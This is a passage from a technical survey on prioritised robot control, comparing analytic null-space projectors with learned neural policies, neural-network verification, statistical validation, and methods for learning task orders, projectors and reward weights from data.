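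(Δ − 2δ)/L,

and throughout that stretch the error exceeds δ. For Δ = 1, δ = 0.1 and L = 10, the width is 0.08. If the variable is the distance to an obstacle in metres, the command is wrong by more than 0.1 over at least 8 centimetres. A robot approaching the obstacle at 0.4 metres per second spends a fifth of a second there.

A steeper network narrows the stretch but reacts more strongly to noise. With L = 100, the stretch narrows to 8 millimetres, and a sensor error of 1 millimetre can change the command by 0.1.

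Near a singularity the mismatch is much worse. In the earlier example with two nearly parallel tasks, the strict law commanded about 57 at an angle of 1° and −57 at −1°. A network that matched both values would need an average slope of more than 3,000 per radian between them. (Few designers would want the network to match them, since no motor could follow the command.)

Analytic transition methods also depart from strict priority around a swap, so none of this is unique to neural networks. But recursive hierarchical projection still exactly protects the tasks ranked above the swapped ones, whereas a network that outputs the whole command may disturb them while changing from one order to the other.

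### A missing proof does not imply bad behaviour

Defenders of learned policies can reply that a network may approximate the projected command so closely that the difference doesn't matter in practice. The mathematics partly supports them. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) note in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* that common classes of networks can approximate any sufficiently regular function to any accuracy, given enough hidden units. A strict law is sufficiently regular away from its jumps, so the result applies to it there.

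Analytic controllers on real robots also fall short of their proven guarantees. The weak elbow motor in the two-hinge arm caused a 45 per cent error in the top task, compared with 3 per cent for the network in the example. A network trained on the real robot might learn to compensate for the weak motor, which the projector cannot do. How well a trained policy protects its important tasks has to be measured.

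The designer loses a way to know the size of the error beforehand. With a projector, an engineer can bound the priority error from the model error and the size of the lower task's request, but no comparable formula gives e for a trained network. Hertneck and colleagues point out that it is generally hard to guarantee in advance that training will reach a required accuracy, because the necessary number of hidden units is unknown and training typically finds only a local optimum. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) also notes that learned policies do not inherently provide the guarantees that safety-critical uses require.

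A weaker guarantee would still be useful. As in Bouyarmane and Kheddar's result for accelerations, feedback keeps the tracking error bounded if the priority error is bounded. If the priority error never exceeds δ and the feedback shrinks tracking errors at a rate k, the tracking error settles to at most δ/k. With δ = 0.03 radians per second and k = 10 per second, the forearm ends up within 0.003 radians (about 0.17 degrees) of its target. For a task such as keeping clear of an obstacle, the designer can add a safety margin of that size. This requires a δ that holds in every state the robot reaches, which the training loss does not provide.

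### Verifying a bound over a region of states

One source of such a bound is a neural-network verifier, a program that tries to prove a statement about a network for a whole region of inputs. Let π(x) be the network's command in state x. The statement to prove is

−δ < J₁(q)π(x) − v₁(x) < δ for every x in a region B.

α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, accepts problems of this form. According to Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, it proves that F(x) > 0 throughout a box of inputs, where F may combine networks with sums, products, sines and cosines. The Jacobian of a jointed arm consists of such terms, so an engineer could write the two inequalities as F(x) = δ − (J₁π − v₁) and F(x) = δ + (J₁π − v₁). Li and colleagues themselves apply the tool to conditions for stability and safety.

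The verifier replaces each nonlinear operation with two straight lines, one never above the function and one never below it. For a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 1, a valid upper line is (x + 1)/2. At x = 0 this line gives 0.5, although the true output is 0. The verifier combines the lines, working backwards through the network, to get a linear lower bound on F over the whole box. If the smallest value of this bound is positive, the statement holds.

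If it isn't, the verifier cuts the box in two and tries again on each part. When a ReLU's input range is split at 0, the ReLU is a straight line on each half, so its bound becomes exact. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these smaller boxes at once. In practice the verifier first searches for a counterexample, and it stops when it has found one, covered the whole box or run out of time. If it runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

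Linear bounds suit priority errors better than simple intervals do. Let the lower task in the two-hinge arm request u = (a, 0), where a lies between −10 and 10. The correct joint velocities are 0.5 + a/2 and 0.5 − a/2, so each lies between −4.5 and 5.5. Adding these intervals shows only that the forearm turns at a rate between −9 and 11. Linear bounds keep the dependence on a, so the a/2 terms cancel and the rate is exactly 1. Null-space motion consists of such cancellations, so a bound that ignores them is useless. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports more generally that interval methods often give vacuous bounds on large domains.

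Strict priority is a property of single instants, so the verifier can check it without following the robot through time. But the proof covers only states in B, and the robot might leave B. To rule that out, the engineer has to verify the motion as well. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines one version of this problem, in which the verifier starts from a set of initial states, allows for a set of disturbances, follows all possible next states for a fixed number of steps, and checks them against a list of unsafe states. Li and colleagues describe another, which uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that decreases as the robot moves. If the function decreases at every state in a region bounded by one of its level curves, and no step leaves the surrounding box, the robot cannot leave the region.

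The same verifier can bound a network's derivatives, so it can also certify the slope L in the continuity argument.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The annual verification competition gives an idea of the scale. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the size of each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Statement to prove |
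|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | A learned controller stabilises a quadrotor that moves in a plane |
| cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | A safety certificate holds at every state in a bounded region |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Turn advice for avoiding aircraft collisions obeys given rules |
| LinearizeNN | 203,000 | 4 | A controller for taxiing aircraft stays close to a linear model |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Small changes to the pixels of one image leave its label unchanged |

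The number of parameters alone is misleading. The VGGNet16 problems concern small neighbourhoods of individual images, and some allow only a single pixel to change. A bound on the priority error has to hold throughout the robot's working range, so it is more like the LSNC-ReLU and cersyve problems, which have at most a few thousand parameters and six state variables. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) already included the quadrotor problem. Its designers replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network to avoid trigonometric functions, so a proof applies to the replacement network and not directly to the quadrotor.

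The best tool in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proving the statement or finding a counterexample. But a seven-joint arm whose policy reads joint angles and speeds has 14 inputs, more than twice as many as the largest of the quadrotor and cersyve problems, and a humanoid has many more.

The number of inputs matters because each ReLU in a network's first layer divides the input space with a flat boundary, and the network follows a different linear formula in each resulting region. Fifty ReLUs in one layer create at most 1,276 regions for two inputs, about 18 million for six and about 1.5 trillion for 14. Verifiers avoid examining most regions individually, but their running time can still grow explosively with the size of the problem. *Hyperlyve* (2026) proves that verifying a Lyapunov function represented by a ReLU network is co-NP-complete,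 which means that no known algorithm avoids this growth in the worst case. Its algorithm enumerates the regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools, which lets it prove the stability of some systems that other verifiers can't handle.

Policies that take camera images raise a further difficulty, because nobody can write down the set of images the camera might deliver. LinearizeNN works around this by placing an image-generating network in front of the controller. The generator produces an image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two variables for the surroundings. The combined network therefore has only four inputs, and a verifier can cover their whole range. The proof then depends on how well the generated images match those from the real camera.

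Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools in 2026. The counts range from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for an early-stage tool with a late bug in its output. They name proofs that another program can check as a longer-term goal.

### Statistical validation

When a network is too large to verify, the designer can test it on random samples and calculate how much the tests prove. Hertneck and colleagues developed this approach for model predictive control, where solving an optimisation at every step is often too slow for the hardware. They train a network to imitate the optimiser, in four stages:

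1. They design a predictive controller that stays stable and within its constraints even if every command is wrong by up to η. It achieves this by planning with constraints slightly tighter than the real ones.
2. They train a network on examples of the controller's commands.
3. They run the network in simulation from random starting states and check whether its command stays within η of the original controller's at every step.
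4. They calculate a lower bound on the probability that a new run would pass the same check, and return to training if the bound is too low.

The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality. If p independent runs pass at a rate of μ̃ and the true probability of passing is μ, then

P(|μ̃ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2pε²).

Hertneck and colleagues tried the method on a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables and one input, the flow of coolant. They set η to 0.0051 and trained a network with hidden layers of 2, 50 and 50 units on 1.6 million examples from a fine grid of states. Of 34,980 test runs, 99.87 per cent passed. At 99 per cent confidence, the inequality gives ε ≈ 0.0087, so at least 99 per cent of runs from random starting states should be stable and satisfy the constraints. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer. The network needed 3 milliseconds per command,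 compared with 0.71 seconds for the optimiser.

About 45 of the test runs failed the check, so the network did not satisfy the error bound everywhere. The result also depends on the tolerance designed into the original controller. With an older design method, the permissible error for the same reactor would have been at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no training could achieve.

The same test could check task priority by counting a run as passed if |J₁e| ≤ δ at every step. This would take less computation than the original check, because calculating J₁π(x) − v₁(x) requires only a matrix multiplication, not solving an optimisation problem. The number of runs required by Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on the number of state variables or the size of the network, so a humanoid policy would need no more runs than the reactor.

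The number of runs depends instead on how small a failure rate the designer wants to establish. If every run passes, the inequality requires about 26,500 runs to show a success rate of 99 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, and about 2.6 million to show 99.9 per cent. A more exact calculation for the case without failures reduces these numbers to 459 and 4,603, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ and 0.999⁴⁶⁰³ are both just under 0.01, but more runs are needed if even one fails.

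An evaluation of prioritised control needs to count failures separately at each priority level. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) instead gives each run a combined score, by default half for stability and half for satisfying the constraints. A policy that is always stable but violates its constraints in 4 per cent of runs would score 0.98, the same as a policy that fails both requirements in 2 per cent of runs. Such an average lets success on one requirement offset failure on the other, which strict priority forbids.

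On a real robot, some of the tolerance has to cover errors in the model. *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019), which applies the approach to a robot arm, subtracts the mismatch between model and robot from the disturbance the controller tolerates, leaving only the remainder for the network's error. It uses a statistical guarantee because a bound for all inputs is difficult to obtain by supervised learning, especially with deep networks. Even the statistical test can be hard to pass. The review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) describes a 2020 controller for which the criterion was difficult to meet at high probability levels, although the controller worked well in practice and ran 200 times faster than the original.

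The resulting guarantee covers a randomly drawn run, whereas strict priority must hold in every state. A 99 per cent success rate allows a robot that makes 1,000 movements a day to fail in about ten of them, and does not limit the size of the priority error in those failures. The guarantee also applies only to starting states drawn in the same way as in the test. If the robot moves to a workplace where obstacles come close more often, failures may become common.

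Verification and statistical validation both apply to one fixed set of parameters, so the designer must repeat them after any further training, even a single update. A network that only supplies u to a projector can keep learning while the robot works, and the proof for task 1 still holds.

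## Can task priorities and null spaces be learned from data?

A network that only supplies u cannot disturb task 1, provided the controller has the right projector and the right order of tasks. Engineers normally specify both by hand. This is difficult if a robot learns to wipe a table by watching a person and hasn't been told how the surface is tilted, or if it has so many tasks that even an expert can't tell which order works best. Researchers have therefore tried to learn the projector, the order of tasks and the weights used in soft priority from data.

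A controller with learned priorities guarantees strict priority only if it still enforces the task order through an exact projection. The order is a discrete choice, so a learning method can get it exactly right and let the analytic projector enforce it. Learned projectors and weights are almost always slightly off because they consist of real numbers estimated from data.

### Estimating a projector from demonstrations

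In *Learning Null Space Projections in Operational Space Formulation*, Lin and Howard (2016) estimate the projector from recorded states and actions, such as joint angles and joint velocities. They assume that every recorded velocity has the form q̇ = J₁⁺v₁ + N₁u, as in the two-task law, with J₁, v₁, u and N₁ all unknown.

They first split each velocity q̇ into a task part, J₁⁺v₁, and a null-space part, w = N₁u, using a method that Towell, Howard and Vijayakumar published in 2010. The two parts are perpendicular, so projecting q̇ onto the direction of w must give w itself. The method models w as a function of the robot's state and searches for the function that comes closest to satisfying this condition across all the recordings.

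A single recording does not determine w. In the two-hinge arm, the velocity (1, 0) is the sum of the task part (0.5, 0.5) and the null-space part (0.5, −0.5), but also of (0.8, 0.4) and (0.2, −0.4), which are perpendicular too. If a second recording has the same posture and the same u but a desired forearm rate of 3 instead of 1, the velocity is (2, 1), and the only non-zero w that fits both recordings is (0.5, −0.5). The demonstrator therefore has to vary the goal of the main task while keeping the secondary behaviour the same, for example by reaching for different objects while always letting the elbow sink to the same resting position.

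Lin and Howard then look for a projector N̂ that leaves every null-space part w unchanged and removes every task part t. They minimise the sum, over all recordings, of

‖w − N̂w‖² + ‖N̂t‖².

Both terms are necessary because the identity matrix makes the first term zero without removing anything, and the zero matrix makes the second term zero by removing everything. The recordings also have to cover all directions of both the task and the null space. If the demonstrator never uses a free direction, the data can't show that it was free.

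Lin and Howard learn a matrix Ĵ, adding rows one at a time until another row would worsen the fit. They then compute the projector analytically as N̂ = I − Ĵ⁺Ĵ. This projector is exact for the task Ĵ describes, but that task may differ from the real one.

The error is the average of ‖N₁u − N̂u‖², divided by the variance of the recorded actions. In one test, a simulated arm with three joints moved in a plane while its task fixed two of the hand's three coordinates (horizontal position, vertical position and orientation). The training data were 50 trajectories of 50 steps each. When the method was given the arm's Jacobian and only had to learn which hand coordinates the task controlled, the average error was between 0.0024 and 0.0032, depending on which two were fixed. When it had to learn the constraint without the Jacobian, the error was between 0.028 and 0.078.

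Manavalan, Ray and Howard (2020), in *Exploiting Ergonomic Priors in Human-to-Robot Task Transfer*, point out that sufficiently varied demonstrations are hard to obtain. If the recordings contain several different tasks, someone must also sort them by task first, which leaves less data for each. They avoid the splitting step by assuming that u is known. People tend to return to comfortable postures, so they model u as a pull towards a posture that scores well in a standard ergonomic assessment. The correct projector then satisfies

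uᵀN₁(q̇ − u) = 0

in every recording, and they search for the N̂ that comes closest. In simulations where u was known exactly, five data points were enough to bring the error below 10⁻¹⁴. With a human demonstrator, u is only an estimate, and any mistake in it carries over to the projector.

### How much a wrong projector lets through

Suppose task 1 has one dimension, and let a be the unit vector in joint space along which joint motion changes it. The learned projector uses an estimate â at an angle θ to a. With two joints, every motion that passes the projector is perpendicular to â, so it makes an angle of 90° − θ with the line of a. A secondary motion that has size 1 after projection therefore changes task 1 at a rate of

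cos(90° − θ) = sin θ.

At θ = 2°, 3.5 per cent of the secondary motion leaks into the task, and at 10°, 17 per cent does. With more than two joints, sin θ is the largest fraction that can leak, and a motion perpendicular to both a and â leaks nothing.

The leak grows in proportion to the secondary motion. In the two-hinge arm, the request u = (10, 0) does not affect the forearm when the projector is exact. If the estimated task direction is off by 2°, the same request can change the forearm's rate by 0.36, compared with a desired rate of 1.

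Missing a whole task dimension is worse than a small angular error. If Ĵ has one row too few, the controller treats a direction that the task constrains as free and does not remove any secondary motion in that direction.

This calculation helps interpret Lin and Howard's error measure. With two joints, the size of N₁u − N̂u is sin θ times the size of u. If secondary motions are about as large as the spread of the recorded actions, their measure is about 0.0012 for an error of 2°. By this rough conversion, the results for the three-joint arm correspond to a leak of 5 to 6 per cent when the Jacobian is known and 17 to 28 per cent when it isn't.

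Leakage matters most when the robot replaces the demonstrated secondary behaviour, and being able to replace it is one of the main reasons for learning a projector. A robot whose joints differ from a human demonstrator's does not need the human's resting posture, and may need its spare joints to avoid obstacles. Lin and Howard tested a secondary behaviour that was not in the training data, and the simulated hand stayed close to its correct path. But a new behaviour can move the robot in directions that the demonstrations did not cover.

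Knowing the Jacobian can also make the projector exact. In the tests with the three-joint arm, the task always fixed two complete coordinates of the hand. An engineer who knows this can replace the learned values with the nearest such pair. If that pair is correct, the projector has no estimation error, because the learned values were used only to select the pair.

### Learning an order and executing it exactly

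Adami, Synodinos and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Execution Hierarchies for Redundant Robots*, keep the projector and learn the order. Their method searches for a "stack of tasks", an ordered list in which each task has a gain, which sets how strongly the controller pursues it, and a flag that switches it on or off. The user provides a cost, such as a weighted sum of pose error, closeness to obstacles and time taken. The search uses genetic programming, which improves a population of candidates by selection and random change:

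1. It runs every stack in simulation and computes the cost.
2. It pairs the stacks and discards the more expensive one in each pair.
3. It refills the population by combining surviving stacks or by randomly changing a task's position, gain or flag.
4. It repeats these steps until the surviving stacks are nearly identical.

Adami and colleagues call this a form of reinforcement learning because the cost of each run guides the search, but they don't train a neural network or any other policy function. The best stack then runs on the robot with its order fixed. Each task passes through the projector for all the tasks above it, so the method passes the test of exact execution.

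Adami and colleagues tried the search on the mobile YuMi, a research robot from ABB with two seven-joint arms on a wheeled base. When only the base moved, the search put obstacle avoidance above reaching the target within two or three generations. When an arm moved too, the final order was obstacle avoidance, reaching, keeping the arm away from singularities and keeping the joints away from their limits. The last two sometimes changed places, depending on the cost function. They also added up to four useless tasks, such as driving in a circle, and the search always switched these off or moved them to the end of the list.

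The learned stacks worked on the real robot without further training. When a person walked up to it, the robot moved away and gave up its target. It reacted more slowly than in simulation because of sensor noise and delays. Without a planner, it also retreated much further than necessary, another example of the shortsightedness of strict priority.

The learned priority order can be wrong even when the projection is exact. In one experiment, the user's objective weighted precision and time equally and did not include distance to obstacles. The search still put obstacle avoidance first, but only because the simulation always added a large penalty for collisions. If that penalty had been too small, the search could have put reaching first, and the projector would then have prevented obstacle avoidance from interfering with reaching.

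The conditions on the hardware and on continuity also still apply. Adami and colleagues limited the joints to 1 radian per second in the laboratory, and a limiter that clips each joint separately can spoil the projection, as it did in the two-hinge arm. The obstacle task has no Jacobian until something comes within range of the sensors. The number of independent rows then changes from zero to one, and by An and Lee's rule the command can jump.

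### Blending several exact hierarchies

Silvério, Calinon and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Priorities from Demonstrations*, learn the priority order from examples instead of a cost function. They list candidate hierarchies, each with its own analytic projectors, and identify the one that explains the demonstrations. In the simplest case, each demonstration is a posture the robot has settled into after doing its tasks as well as it can. A controller using the hierarchy that produced these postures would not move the robot any further, but one using a different hierarchy would, by an amount that varies between demonstrations. The hierarchy with the least variation in this movement is therefore the most likely.

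The controller does not simply select that hierarchy. It treats each candidate's joint velocity as the centre of a Gaussian distribution, which is narrow if the candidate showed little variation, and multiplies the distributions together. Statisticians call such a combination a product of experts. For two candidates with commands q̇₁ and q̇₂, the result is

q̇ = (Γ₁ + Γ₂)⁻¹(Γ₁q̇₁ + Γ₂q̇₂),

where the matrices Γ₁ and Γ₂ are larger for narrower distributions.

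Each candidate hierarchy respects its own order of priority, but the mixture may respect neither. Suppose task A requires the single joint to have a velocity of 1 and task B requires 0. If the hierarchy with A on top has a precision of 100 and the one with B on top has a precision of 1, the command is 100/101, or about 0.99. Task A then has an error of about 1 per cent, which comes from the hierarchy with B on top. Cleaner demonstrations reduce this error, but it disappears only if that hierarchy has zero weight.

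Silvério and colleagues accept this compromise because it lets the robot change gradually from one priority order to another. In a simulation with a three-joint arm, shifting the weights between two conflicting hierarchies produced a smooth transition. When both tasks were achievable, the arm carried them out with negligible error, whatever the weights. The researchers acknowledge that the controller does not check whether its compromise between conflicting tasks is satisfactory.

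They tested the method on COMAN, a humanoid whose arms share three waist joints, so reaching with one hand can keep the other from its target when the targets are far apart. After training on demonstrations in which one arm had priority, the robot always reached that arm's target, and reached the other only when both were possible. The same learned model worked on WALK-MAN, a larger humanoid, because the model describes the motion of the hands instead of individual joints.

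In simulation, Centauro, a four-legged robot with wheels and a humanoid upper body, had three tasks: positioning its base, positioning its hands and orienting its hands. These tasks have six possible priority orders. The method correctly identified the order used to produce 12 demonstrations, and did the same for a second order with 12 new demonstrations.

These demonstrations came from controllers that already used one of the candidate hierarchies, so the candidates always included a correct one. People may not follow any strict order of priority. The controller also needs the target of every task, and a longer list of candidates requires more demonstrations.

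Even the individual candidate hierarchies for Centauro are not fully strict, because they use successive projection, which can leave the middle task unprotected. A designer could make the execution exact by using stacked projectors and running only the winning hierarchy, but this would cause a jump whenever the winning hierarchy changes.

### Learning the higher task as a correction

Kober and Peters (2012), in *Learning Prioritized Control of Motor Primitives*, learned prioritised control without an analytic projector. They taught a Barrett WAM robot arm to bounce a table tennis ball on a racket by combining three movements: hitting the ball, moving the racket under it and tilting the racket. They recorded 30 seconds of each movement separately and fitted a linear control law to each, starting with the lowest priority. For each higher-priority movement, they fitted only a correction, which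 is the difference between the command that movement requires and the command the lower levels already produce.

They trained a controller for each of the six possible orders and counted how many times it hit the ball before missing. The table gives the averages.

| Order, highest priority first | Hits in simulation | Hits on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Hit, move, tilt | 11.35 | 2.30 |
| Hit, tilt, move | 10.85 | 1.70 |
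| Move, hit, tilt | 9.05 | 1.40 |
| Move, tilt, hit | 7.75 | 1.40 |
| Tilt, hit, move | 5.90 | 1.30 |
| Tilt, move, hit | 5.35 | 1.30 |
| One model for all movements, no order | 5.70 | 1.10 |

In simulation, the best order produced twice as many hits as a single model trained on the same data. The differences on the real arm are much less certain, because the standard deviations are about 0.5 to 1 hit, and Kober and Peters call these results preliminary. Trying every order also becomes impractical with more movements, since four have 24 possible orders and five have 120.

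Execution is only approximate, because any error in a fitted correction becomes a priority error. The correction depends on the higher movement's goal and the joint state, but not on the lower movement's current command. If that command is ten times larger than in training, the correction does not cancel the excess, whereas a projector would.

### Learning priority from variation

A demonstrator who places a peg in a hole is precise at the end of the movement and less careful on the way. In *Probabilistic Prioritization of Movement Primitives*, Paraschos, Lioutikov and colleagues use such differences to set task priorities. They compute each task's variance across the demonstrations at every moment and give high priority to tasks with low variance, so priorities can change during a movement.

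The controller works with accelerations and replaces the pseudoinverse of J with

J† = SJᵀ(R + JSJᵀ)⁻¹,

where R is the variance of the important task and S is the variance of the secondary joint motion. It then sends the secondary motion through I − J†J, a softened null-space projector. Let J be a single row of length 1, and let R and S be the plain numbers r and s. The important task then receives a fraction

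r/(r + s)

of the secondary motion it should be protected from. If r is a hundredth of s, about 1 per cent gets through. If the two are equal, half of it does.

The projection is exact only when r = 0. Paraschos and colleagues show that their controller then becomes one of the classical strict controllers, which can be numerically unstable near a singularity. Their formula is a general form of damping, but the demonstrations set the amount, which an engineer would otherwise choose by hand.

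The method was used to teach a KUKA arm three movements, with ten demonstrations of each. After an obstacle was put in its way, the arm was shown one additional movement that avoided it. The table compares the learned priorities with standard prioritised control over ten runs per movement.

| Movement | Obstacle avoided, learned | Obstacle avoided, standard | Hand error, learned | Hand error, standard |
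|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching a bottle | 90% | 100% | 0.48 cm | 12.83 cm |
| Dropping a peg into a bowl | 100% | 100% | 0.67 cm | 3.21 cm |
| Pushing a button | 100% | 100% | 0.45 cm | 2.12 cm |

The learned controller was far more accurate than the standard one, but it hit the obstacle in one run out of 30. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the obstacle is. The standard controller did not enforce its priorities strictly either, because Paraschos and colleagues gave it a damping term and tuned it to reduce the hand error.

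Soft priorities make it easier to collect demonstrations. In another experiment, the iCub humanoid leaned on a table with its left hand while reaching for an object with its right. A teacher demonstrating this would have to move both arms and watch the torso at the same time, so Paraschos and colleagues taught each arm separately. The robot managed all nine combinations of three support points and three objects, with average errors between 1.7 and 4.2 centimetres.

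Variance is a poor guide to importance when the task is an inequality. A person may pass an obstacle at 10 centimetres in one demonstration and 50 in the next, because any distance above the minimum is fine. This high variance would give collision avoidance a low priority. Paraschos and colleagues note that their method reproduces the data it is given rather than the user's intention.

### Learning the weights

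Another group of methods learns only the weights of a soft-priority controller. Dehio, Reinhart and Steil published one in 2015, and Modugno, Neumann and colleagues proposed another in *Learning soft task priorities for control of redundant robots* (2016). As Silvério and colleagues explain, both start from a given set of elementary tasks and a score for the complete movement. An optimiser called CMA-ES then searches for the weights with the best score. It draws candidate weights at random, tests them, and shifts the next draw towards the most successful.

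Dehio and colleagues keep each weight constant, whereas Modugno and colleagues let the weights change during the movement. They build each weight from smooth, bell-shaped functions spread over the movement, and the optimiser adjusts the heights of these functions, so a task can fade in or out gradually. The individual task controllers can remain analytic.

This combination does not enforce strict priority. As with hand-set weights, a strong enough pull from a lower-priority task can override a more important one, and the optimiser can correct for this only if such a pull occurs in its tests.

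Weights that depend only on time also don't adjust when the robot is delayed. If a person holds the arm back for a second, the weights keep changing on schedule, and a task may lose its priority before the robot reaches the point where that priority matters.

A designer can still combine learned weights with strict priority by using them only below a projector. With the command

q̇ = J₁⁺v₁ + N₁(w₂u₂ + w₃u₃),

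tasks 2 and 3 may compete under any learned weights w₂ and w₃, but neither can affect task 1.

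## Do end-to-end whole-body policies keep high-priority tasks intact?

In an end-to-end whole-body policy, one network commands the legs, base and arms together, with no projector between it and the motors, so any priority among tasks has to come from training. This is risky on legged robots. *Pixel* (2026) explains that small errors in the predicted joint motion can upset the robot's balance or its contact with the ground. Many teams therefore let the network choose only the motion of the hands or feet and leave the joints to an analytic whole-body controller. Others train the network to control the whole body, usually with a weighted reward or with data from another controller.

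### Priority as a weight in the reward

In reinforcement learning, the reward for a whole-body policy is usually a weighted sum with terms for each task. Elanjimattathil Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking*, trained a policy of this kind for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot carrying a six-joint arm. The network sets targets for all 18 joints 50 times a second. Most of its tracking rewards have the form

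w exp(−e²/s),

where e is the error, w is the weight, and s sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. For the position of the hand, w = 5 and s = 0.005, with e in metres. The reward lost at each step is then:

| Hand error | Reward lost |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0.001 |
| 1 cm | 0.10 |
| 5 cm | 1.97 |
| 20 cm | 4.998 |
| 30 cm | 5.000 |

The first millimetre of error barely lowers the reward, as in any soft priority with a squared error. The exponential also penalises a 30-centimetre error hardly more than a 20-centimetre one, so once the hand is far off target, the policy has almost no incentive to stop a lower-priority task from pushing it further away. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) adapts the width of the curve to the current error so that the reward keeps a usable gradient for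 training, but the policy still trades one task off against another.

The rewards for walking and for hand tracking can conflict. Walking is most efficient with a level body, but reaching a distant target may require the robot to tilt. Walking also tolerates errors in the body's speed that would make hand tracking inaccurate. When Elanjimattathil Vijayan and colleagues trained a policy on the plain sum of the rewards, it tracked the hand's target well but stood still when commanded to walk. Their published weights may explain this. Ignoring a command to walk forward at 0.25 metres per second, the fastest in training, lowers the reward by about 0.9 per step, less than half the reduction from letting the hand stray by 5 centimetres.

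### What separate critics change

As a remedy, Elanjimattathil Vijayan and colleagues use three critics in the same paper, one each for walking, hand tracking and footstep timing. A critic is a network, separate from the policy, that learns to predict future reward during training. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the critic predicted, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. The researchers normalise each critic's advantages to a common scale and add them up.

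With this change, the policy learned to walk and track at the same time. It also became insensitive to how heavily each group of rewards was weighted. When the researchers multiplied all the walking rewards or all the tracking rewards by 5 or 10, the policy with three critics performed about as before, whereas a policy with one critic learned only the task whose rewards had been increased. Normalisation cancels the factor because multiplying a group's rewards by 10 also multiplies the spread of its advantages by 10, and the advantages are divided by that spread.

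Separate critics therefore stop one task from crowding out another, but they don't rank the tasks. Suppose an action's normalised scores are −1 for walking, +1.5 for tracking and 0 for the footsteps. The total is +0.5, so training encourages the action even if walking was meant to come first. Raising the walking rewards wouldn't restore the ranking, because normalisation removes the increase.

A curriculum, which presents easier problems first, doesn't establish a ranking either. Elanjimattathil Vijayan and colleagues specified the hand's motion relative to the robot's body for the first 3,000 training iterations, until the robot could walk steadily, and then switched to a frame that ignores the body's tilt. This determined what the network learned first, but later updates could still trade steady walking for better tracking.

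The resulting policy was accurate. In simulation, its average hand errors compare as follows with those of a whole-body model predictive controller (MPC), in centimetres:

| Hand trajectory | Learned, standing | Learned, walking | MPC, standing | MPC, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.95 | 0.93 | 2.07 | 1.95 |
| Circle | 0.80 | 1.37 | 2.39 | 3.27 |
| Sweep of the workspace | 2.33 | 4.08 | 32.44 | 33.46 |

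The MPC's error exceeded 30 centimetres in the sweep, so the controller probably failed to follow the trajectory at all. On the real robot, the learned policy's error ranged from 1.7 centimetres on slow straight lines to 7.3 centimetres on a fast semicircle around the body.

The difference in error between standing and walking is a rough measure of interference, because the hand's task stays the same while the legs' task changes. On the circle, walking added 0.57 centimetres to the learned policy's average error and 0.88 centimetres to the MPC's. But these are averages, and walking also shakes the robot in ways unrelated to priority.

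One other experiment did record the maximum error as well as the average. The robot had to hold its hand still in space while its body moved at up to 0.2 metres per second. The hand was off by 1.56 centimetres on average and 2.87 at most. This is a good result, but all the body speeds were within the range used in training, and the arm could compensate for much of the motion. A harder test would be a body command that takes the hand's target out of reach. If the hand had strict priority, the body would have to stop, but the paper reports no such trial. It does report that the real robot occasionally reached the limit of its shoulder joint and triggered a safety mechanism. HQP would normally give that limit the highest priority.

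An average can also hide where a policy is weak. *Efficient Learning of A Unified Policy For Whole-body Manipulation and Locomotion Skills* (2025) tested another legged robot with an arm on 5,000 random hand poses. Accuracy was best in front of the body, where most of the training motions were, and worst behind and below it. The paper uses the 60th-percentile error as its measure of accuracy, so the errors for the worst 2,000 poses could be ten times larger without changing the score.

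### Ending the episode when a constraint fails

Training can also protect an important task by ending the episode when the robot violates a constraint, so the policy loses all the reward it could still have earned. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues use Constraints as Terminations, in which a violation ends the episode with some probability (1 for a hard constraint).

Termination is closer to strict priority than a weight is, but it still allows a violation to be traded for reward. If the expected remaining reward is 100 units, a 0.1 per cent risk of termination reduces it by 0.1 units. Taking that risk is worthwhile if it adds more than 0.1 units of reward from a lower-priority task.

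Negative rewards can reverse the effect. Because the method multiplies rewards by the probability that the episode continues, a penalty of −2 for using too much power shrinks to −1 when a violation lowers that probability to 50 per cent. Violating a hard constraint reduces the penalty to zero. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid this by rewarding low power use instead of penalising high use, and do the same for smoothness and stability.

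In tests on a simulated four-legged robot with an arm under lunar gravity, the policy violated no hard constraint, and its average hand error was 3.22 centimetres. It violated soft constraints for as little as a tenth of the time that an unconstrained policy did. The tests measure constraint violations while the robot pursues a less important task, as a test of priority should. But the commands were a sample of ordinary ones, not chosen as the most likely to cause a violation.

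Without such protection, violations can be frequent. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) reports that a learned walking policy on a real robot violated joint constraints about ten times a second, mostly by exceeding torque limits. In simulation, the unprotected policy stayed upright about as long as controllers that enforced the constraints, so time before a fall is a poor indicator of whether a policy respects its limits.

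### Learning from a whole-body controller's data

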